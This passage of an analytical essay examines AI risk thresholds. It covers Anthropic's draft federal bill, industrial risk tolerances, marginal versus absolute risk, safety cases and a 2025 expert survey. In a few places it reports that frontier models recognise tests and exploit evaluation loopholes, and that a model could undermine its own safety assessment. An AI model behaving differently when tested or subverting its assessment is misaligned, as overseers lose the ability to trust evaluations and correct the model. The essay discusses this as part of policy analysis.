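Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the company had "pulled directly" from California law for the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, reproduces the statement. This is a clear documented citation, but the precedent is another AI law. The drafters also gave the figures a different job and changed the conditions around them:

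| Text | Size of harm | Words for likelihood | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final version | Mass casualties or $500 million | "Unreasonable risk" | Whether the company may release the model |
| SB 53 | More than 50 people or $1 billion | "Foreseeable and material" | What the company must assess and disclose |
| Anthropic's draft | More than 50 people or $1 billion | Foreseeable and imminent | Whether the government may block the model |

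A figure that is reasonable for deciding what a company should disclose may be too high for deciding when a government may act. The draft's list of causes is also shorter than California's, which includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. The draft doesn't make Anthropic's fourth risk, AI that speeds up AI development, a ground for blocking a model, although it deals with that risk elsewhere.

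The word "imminent" makes the biggest difference. If evaluators found that an unreleased model could help a beginner make a dangerous pathogen, but the laboratory work would take 18 months, the risk would be foreseeable, but a judge might not consider it imminent. If the developer planned to publish the model's weights the following week, waiting until an attack was close would be too late, because nobody could recall the copies. SB 1047 also referred to an imminent risk as one of the grounds for a fine, but it didn't require the risk to be imminent before banning a release.

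The procedure would make blocking a model harder still. Evaluators would have to report an "imminent enumerated risk" to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The department would then have to persuade a federal court. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft didn't require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

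### Workplaces and reactors as precedents for the draft

Cimino defended the draft with precedents from other industries. Cimino wanted judges to be able to rule quickly on blocking a model when a danger is urgent, and compared this with how the law already handles urgent workplace and chemical hazards. Cimino also argued that halting a model is a substantial power and that the law should guard against its abuse.

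Mowshowitz replied that workplace and chemical hazards are ordinary dangers, for which a society can weigh harms against benefits, while some mistakes with frontier AI would be permanent. Mowshowitz added that workplace law lets the government get a temporary court order without first notifying the employer. The danger must threaten death or serious physical harm, but the law sets no minimum of 50 victims. The precedent Cimino chose therefore supports a much lower threshold than the draft's.

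Anthropic had a practical reason for wanting a judge involved. In June 2026 the Commerce Department had used export controls on the company's Fable model, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw it from the public. The Institute for Law & AI called this a de facto licensing regime and said federal legislation was urgently needed. Mowshowitz would let the government block a model and then let the company quickly challenge the order in court. This seems better suited to irreversible harms, though a mistaken order could still harm the developer and its customers.

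The draft would also override some state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53. Cimino cited the Atomic Energy Act and the federal rules on high-risk medical devices as examples of federal law overriding state law. But both industries have strong federal regulators. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors, and the Food and Drug Administration has to approve most high-risk devices before they are sold. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or decide what counts as a safe model.

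Hashim compares the draft unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. That bill would override many of the same state laws but would set standards for evaluators. The tobacco case in the governor's report is a warning, since weak federal cigarette rules also overrode stronger state efforts. Anthropic's own *Policy on the AI Exponential* had opposed overriding state law unless Congress passed something at least as strong as the company's full proposal.

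After the criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite the provisions on state law, and Cimino said it was probably time to re-evaluate the risk thresholds. Lowering the figure from 50 people to 10 would let the government act against smaller disasters. A court would still have to decide how likely and how imminent a disaster must be before the government could block a model.

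## Whether industrial tolerances can be carried over to general-purpose AI

The argument for applying industrial risk limits to general-purpose AI has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Society has settled how much risk it accepts from dangerous technologies.
2. Frontier AI resembles those technologies in the ways that matter.
3. Researchers can estimate its risk well enough to compare it with a limit.
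4. Similar limits should therefore apply to frontier AI.

The argument for carrying over industrial tolerances works best when AI takes over a job that existing rules cover. If a manufacturer put a language model in an airliner's flight controls, passengers would have no reason to accept a higher chance of a crash than before, and the regulator would already have a limit for that risk. A general-purpose model released to the public has no fixed job, which makes every premise of the argument harder to defend.

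### Whether society has already decided

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that society decided how much risk to accept from older technologies, and that AI developers are now making that decision themselves. They separate risk tolerance, the amount of risk a society will bear, from a risk threshold, the level above which someone must act. Engineers can calculate how many people a reactor might kill, but whether its electricity is worth that risk is a political question. Chauncey Starr, whose risk figures for reactors they cite, made the same distinction. He thought that a technologist's role in a democracy ends with measuring the risks, and that putting technical experts in charge of the decision is a sign of autocracy.

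Khlaaf and Myers West argue that American safety limits mostly came from deliberation among elected representatives, regulators and experts, even during the Cold War. They accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of bypassing that process and justifying loose standards by citing a race with China and speculative existential risks. As a result, they argue, people with a stake in the technology decide how many deaths it may cause.

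Their main concern is military AI, such as models that help analysts choose targets. They expect weak military safety standards to spread to civilian AI, because the two sets of standards influence each other. They also reject average human performance as a safety limit, because AI systems fail differently and less predictably than people. They want new bodies that bring together civil society, legislatures and courts to set tolerances, including how many deaths to accept and whose safety counts.

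This argument is persuasive about who ought to decide, but the history only partly supports it. British ministers did judge the risk at Canvey Island to be just tolerable after Parliament had discussed it. But the aviation figure began as an engineering calculation, and American nuclear commissioners chose their 0.1% by judgement. The British and Swiss upper limits for an accident that kills 1,000 people also differ by a factor of 100,000, so a drafter who wanted to follow society's view would have to choose which country's view to use.

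Defenders of the older limits can reply that a limit may become legitimate without a vote if people live under it for decades and could have had their representatives change it. This argument seems fair for aviation. But people accept the risk of flying because they want to travel, so their acceptance is little evidence of what risk they would accept from AI.

Khlaaf and Myers West's own reasoning supports the same conclusion. If a tolerance has to come from public deliberation about a technology, copying a number from reactors would skip it. They want AI inside weapons and other safety-critical systems to meet the limits already set for those systems, and call for new deliberation about the tolerances for AI.

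### Novelty and generality

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, AI experts and representatives of the nuclear and aviation industries discussed the comparison between those industries and AI. The UK AI Security Institute and the OECD convened the session, which included people from Google DeepMind, Meta, the EU AI Office, the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body) and two non-profits, Humane Intelligence and SaferAI. OECD.AI's blog post on the session, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI: Insights from the AI Action Summit*, covers this part of the discussion under the heading "Beware the analogy".

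Participants saw two obstacles to setting aviation-style limits for AI. Frontier systems are new and keep changing, so there is little data on past incidents, and they are general-purpose, so it is hard to work out what could go wrong. Some participants objected that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

Starr wrote about acceptable risk in 1969, when nobody could yet estimate the overall risk of an ordinary reactor. The United States did not adopt final nuclear safety goals until 1986, and even then it did not use them to decide individual licences. This precedent supports starting to debate AI tolerances now, but it gives little reason to expect that a number adopted now would be usable, especially since AI models change much faster than reactors did.

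Khlaaf and Myers West take the objection about generality further, arguing that good scores on general tasks can't show that a model is safe for military command. Their comparison is with aviation, where authorities approve a particular design against requirements for that kind of aircraft, and nobody certifies a "generic" vehicle for every use.

This argument is convincing for ordinary malfunctions, whose consequences depend on where someone installs the model. It is weaker for deliberate misuse, because a terrorist chooses the use and the developer can test for it in advance. A regulator could account for a model's generality by setting a separate limit for each kind of harm, such as biological attacks, instead of one limit for the whole model.

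The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from AI, describes two other differences in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. The worst accident in a mature industry is far smaller than human extinction, and a reactor can't subvert its own safety assessment. MIRI mentions them while arguing that AI companies fail to meet even the basic expectations of mature fields. On this view, an industrial limit would be a minimum standard for AI, and the differences are a reason to be stricter.

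Any limit is also harder to enforce if a model can undermine its own assessment. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a proposal for models whose weights anyone can download, reports that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, more testing of the same kind won't correct the resulting error in the assessment.

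### Whether anyone can estimate the risk

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but no past event is similar enough to extinction caused by AI. The second is to calculate the probability from a trusted theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics of large ones, but AI risk depends on technological progress and on how people govern AI. The third is personal judgement, which is the only one left for estimating the risk of extinction from AI.

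Judgements vary enormously. In a forecasting tournament held in late 2022, participants spent months trying to persuade one another. Their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 were:

| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Experienced forecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

A good track record doesn't show whom to believe either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1%. For a one-in-a-million event, the second is wrong by a factor of 10,000. But such events are rare and the penalty for overestimating them is tiny, so the two forecasters' scores are almost the same. If ε is the lowest probability the second forecaster will give, an observer needs roughly 1/ε⁴ forecasts to tell them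 apart under a common scoring rule that uses logarithms. With ε = 0.01, that is

1 ÷ 0.01⁴ = 100 million forecasts.

Under another common rule, which squares the errors, the number is about a trillion. Aviation engineers have a similar problem, since no practical amount of testing can confirm a rate of one failure per billion hours.

Narayanan and Kapoor also object on democratic grounds. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and in their view a guess is not enough. They accept that forecasters can in principle give a probability for a unique event, but think the existing estimates for AI have too little basis. They conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible.

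A reader of the essay replied that if nobody knows the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and that a sensible policy should also help if the risk turns out to be high. Much of this disagreement is about the burden of proof, which Narayanan and Kapoor place on those who want restrictions. Under British safety law, the company has to show that it could not reasonably have done more. Applying industrial tolerances to AI probably requires putting the burden of proof on the company too, because a limit does little if the regulator must first prove that a company has exceeded it.

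Another reply is that a rough estimate is enough when the gap is large. If the forecasters' median of 0.38% is spread evenly over the 78 years to 2100, the yearly risk is

0.0038 ÷ 78 = 0.00005, or about 1 in 20,000.

The forecasters' median estimate of extinction risk is 5,000 times Stuart Russell's looser limit of 1 in 100 million a year. Even if the median were 100 times too high, it would still exceed that limit. But at least a quarter of the forecasters gave figures close to zero, some of which may be below the limit, and Narayanan and Kapoor would say that the median is no better founded than those figures.

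The case against estimating risk is much stronger for extinction than for smaller harms, for which records exist. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk in a scenario without language models, using historical frequencies, incident reports and expert review, and then estimates how much the models add. To check that a cybersecurity expert was scrutinising the numbers, the researchers falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent for review, along with the reasons given for them. This is a good precaution, though it tested only one reviewer.

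*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) covers crimes such as phishing, data theft and ransomware attacks on small companies. It links the steps of an attack in a Bayesian network, a model in which the probability of one event can depend on others. Suppose criminals make 1,000 ransomware attempts a year without AI, 5% succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The baseline is

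1,000 × 0.05 × $200,000 = $10 million a year.

If AI raised the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 8%, the total would rise by $14 million to $24 million. These figures are invented. The published models assume that every attacker in the scenario makes full use of AI, so they estimate how much risk AI could add, which may be more than it adds today.

Police and insurers have records that can support the baseline for ransomware. They have far fewer records of biological attacks that kill thousands, and the 2025 methodology notes that loss of control has no baseline. Industrial limits on large accidents are therefore hardest to apply to the AI scenarios that most resemble such accidents. Ziosi and colleagues say researchers may have to rely on expert judgement where data are missing, so part of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection still applies.

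*CENTRY* (2026) proposes a "risk budget" that limits the acceptable risk from each component of an AI system, much as British regulators divided aviation's target among 100 failure conditions. It updates its risk estimates by observing the system in use. But it defines risk as expected harm, so one death a year and a one-in-a-million yearly chance of a million deaths would count equally against the budget. Several industrial regulators deliberately treat the second as worse.

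### Absolute limits and marginal risk

Even if researchers could estimate the risk from AI well, a developer might measure a different kind of risk from the one an industrial limit restricts. Industrial limits are usually absolute, so a plant has to meet them however dangerous other plants are. AI developers increasingly assess marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to a baseline.

The industry's case for focusing on marginal risk is reasonable. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), safety frameworks are most valuable when a model is more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools". Preventing a model from repeating information that is readily available in library books protects nobody. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that marginal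 risk is also easier to measure, because catastrophes are too rare to provide good evidence of absolute risk.

Williams and colleagues are particularly worried about the use of competitors' models as a baseline. Of 13 organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025, at least six referred to this baseline, explicitly or implicitly. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. The closest parallel they mention is virus research, where one more laboratory may add little risk if others already study the same virus, but those laboratories work under strict outside oversight.

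Small increases in risk can together exceed an absolute limit even if no single release looks dangerous. In a hypothetical example, the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills at least 1,000 people is 10 in a million without AI. A regulator would tolerate an extra 100 in a million from all AI models together, which is the British upper limit of 1 in 10,000. Companies instead approve any model that raises the current risk by no more than 10%. Together they release 12 models a year, and each one raises the risk by the full 10%.

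| Models released | Total yearly risk, per million | Added by the latest model | Added by all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 31 | 3 | 21 |
| 24 | 98 | 9 | 88 |
| 26 | 119 | 11 | 109 |
| 36 | 309 | 28 | 299 |

The 26th model breaks the regulator's limit early in the third year, although it passed the same test as the first. After three years, AI has added three times the tolerable amount.

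Koessler and colleagues recommend stating added risk in absolute terms, which would slow this growth. If each model could add at most 1 in a million, the companies would need 101 releases, or more than eight years, to exceed the limit. They would still exceed it eventually, because the rule applies to each release, not to the total.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* traces the problem to the choice of baseline. A "pre-AI" baseline is a world without modern AI, for example one with only 2023 technology. A "post-AI" baseline includes the riskiest models already available. With a pre-AI baseline, the company releasing the 26th model would compare a risk level of 119 with the baseline of 10 and find a nearly twelvefold increase. Developers often don't make clear which baseline they use. Raman and colleagues also warn that using existing models as the baseline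 could let risk grow exponentially, and they especially oppose judging a company's open-weight models against its own earlier ones.

Companies can reply that holding back the 26th model achieves little if 25 others offer almost the same help. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI allowed itself to relax safeguards in response to a rival only if doing so didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It also promised to announce the change and to stay more protective than the rival.

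Williams and colleagues reply that the total risk from misuse stays the same only under demanding conditions: criminals must know about the rival's weaker model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. The number of accidents, such as harmful medical advice, depends on how many people use poorly protected models, so a second such model adds victims. If two models each had an independent 1% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one did so would be almost 2%.

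The forum post *marginal risk is bs* makes the simpler objection that, with only three to ten frontier developers, each one's share should be at least about a tenth of the total risk, so if the total is enormous, no share can be negligible. One commenter disputed the arithmetic by imagining three developers, each independently 80% likely to cause a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is then 99.2%, and removing one developer lowers it by only 3.2 percentage points, to 96%. The commenter is right that a developer's marginal contribution can be small. But the example is also a good argument against using marginal risk as a safety standard, since all three developers could cite their small contributions to justify continuing.

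Courts have faced a similar problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each mine can truthfully argue that the worker would have fallen ill even without exposure there, but some jurisdictions would still hold every mine liable.

Industrial limits also let some risk accumulate. American and British nuclear limits apply to each plant or site, so the total national risk rises with every new reactor. This matters less for reactors than for AI models, because countries build reactors slowly and each one mainly endangers people nearby, whereas every new AI model could endanger the same people as the last.

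### The dispute over safety cases

A developer that accepted an industrial limit would need to show that its model met the limit. Several older industries use safety cases for this, and some AI companies have adopted the term. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI developers use the vocabulary of safety engineering but leave out the limits that give it meaning, which they call "safety revisionism."

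In traditional practice, someone first decides how much risk is tolerable, engineers then derive a target from that limit, and the safety case is the argument that a particular system meets the target in a particular setting. Google DeepMind's framework described a robustness target "set based on a safety case", which reverses the order. Anthropic's policy called for an "affirmative case" that a model would not autonomously undermine safety measures or cause a large-scale catastrophe. Khlaaf and Myers West object that such claims come without numbers or clear definitions of words like "catastrophe".

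They make the same complaint about "red-teaming". In computer security, the term means staging a realistic attack to see whether an organisation detects it and responds. In AI, it usually means probing a model for harmful answers. They worry that military officials who recognise the old terms will assume that a product meets the old standards.

Khlaaf and Myers West use safety integrity levels to show what AI lacks, because when an engineer claims level 3, others can check the claim. The example is useful, but their description of the levels as risk thresholds isn't quite right. The levels depend on a tolerable accident frequency, which someone would still have to choose if an AI company adopted them.

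*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest defence of carrying over industrial tolerances. It divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. In its sample objective, a model poses unacceptable risk if it has a yearly probability of 1 in 10 million or more of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. This shows that an AI safety case can include an industrial-style limit. The choice of precedent still matters, because a risk just below that figure would satisfy the British limit for 1,000 deaths but not the Swiss one.

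The argument in Buhl and colleagues' sketch is that the model isn't capable enough to cause serious harm, and the evidence includes capability tests and outside red-teaming. Such tests can show that a model fails at dangerous tasks, but they don't produce a probability like 1 in 10 million. Buhl and colleagues say the sketch is only an illustration and don't claim it would be sufficient even for near-term systems.

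There is also a historical argument for safety cases. Industries such as energy and transport once relied on detailed design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, critics argued that following the rules had not made companies examine their own systems thoroughly. A safety case starts from the assumption that a system is unsafe and lets the developer choose how to show otherwise, which suits a technology whose safeguards keep changing.

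The two sides disagree about scope. Khlaaf and Myers West think nobody can assess a model's safety without a specific use or setting. Buhl and colleagues would allow a safety case for open-ended use by the public, with conditions. In their sketch, the case allows for a year of expected improvements in prompting and in the tools built around the model, and the developer has to write a new one when the model's improvement exceeds that allowance. This is a sensible safeguard against out-of-date evidence, but it doesn't supply the list of hazards an engineer would expect for a defined use.

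Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. They also say that nobody yet knows how to assure the safety of much more capable systems. Ziosi and colleagues question whether the method suits AI at all, since engineers designed it for mature systems and it can't rule out unknown risks. Khlaaf and Myers West have more confidence in the traditional method. They answer the common charge of confirmation bias by saying that engineers can add "defeaters", which are claims meant to break the argument.

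Their criticism is justified for most published company frameworks, which don't state a complete risk tolerance. It is a weaker objection to safety cases as a method for AI, because a regulator could set the limit and require developers to argue that their systems stay within it.

### What experts said in the 2025 survey

Schuett and colleagues published the first survey of expert opinion on AI thresholds in August 2025. They had invited 379 people in the autumn of 2024, including 268 from an OECD network of AI experts, and 166 took part (43.8%). Respondents rated 98 statements from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). These averages bear most directly on industrial limits:

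| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| Conflicts of interest can affect how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Companies may play down risks to stay within thresholds | 1.44 |
| A lack of reliable estimates makes risk thresholds hard to set and apply | 1.23 |
| Panels of different stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Risk thresholds from other industries may not apply to AI | 0.82 |
| Expert opinion should be a basis for risk thresholds | 0.63 |
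| Thresholds from other industries should be a basis for risk thresholds | 0.61 |
| Cost-benefit analysis should be a basis for risk thresholds | 0.59 |
| The risks people accept in daily life should be a basis for risk thresholds | -0.02 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | -0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | -1.43 |

Respondents mildly supported using other industries' thresholds and, slightly more strongly, doubted that those thresholds apply to AI. The two views are compatible, since someone can treat a figure as a starting point and still expect it to fit badly. The small difference between the averages means little, because the statements came from separate questions and fewer people answered the later one. Respondents were neutral (0.00) on whether exceeding a risk threshold should trigger a strict rule such as a ban on release.

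Respondents outside the private sector tended to agree that capability thresholds should be derived from risk thresholds (0.70), while those in the private sector were neutral (-0.08). Deriving capability thresholds this way is the step that would bring an industrial probability into a company's decisions.

The survey by Schuett and colleagues has limits. It did not ask whether thresholds are a good idea, so its questions may have implied that they are. Many respondents skipped questions, and most answered before the majority of companies had published their safety frameworks.

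Respondents supported the British principle of reducing risks to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) more than they supported other industries' numerical tolerances. They agreed (average 0.90) that the ALARP duty should apply to AI companies whose risks fall between the acceptable and unacceptable levels. The Seoul commitments and the final EU code both left that duty out.
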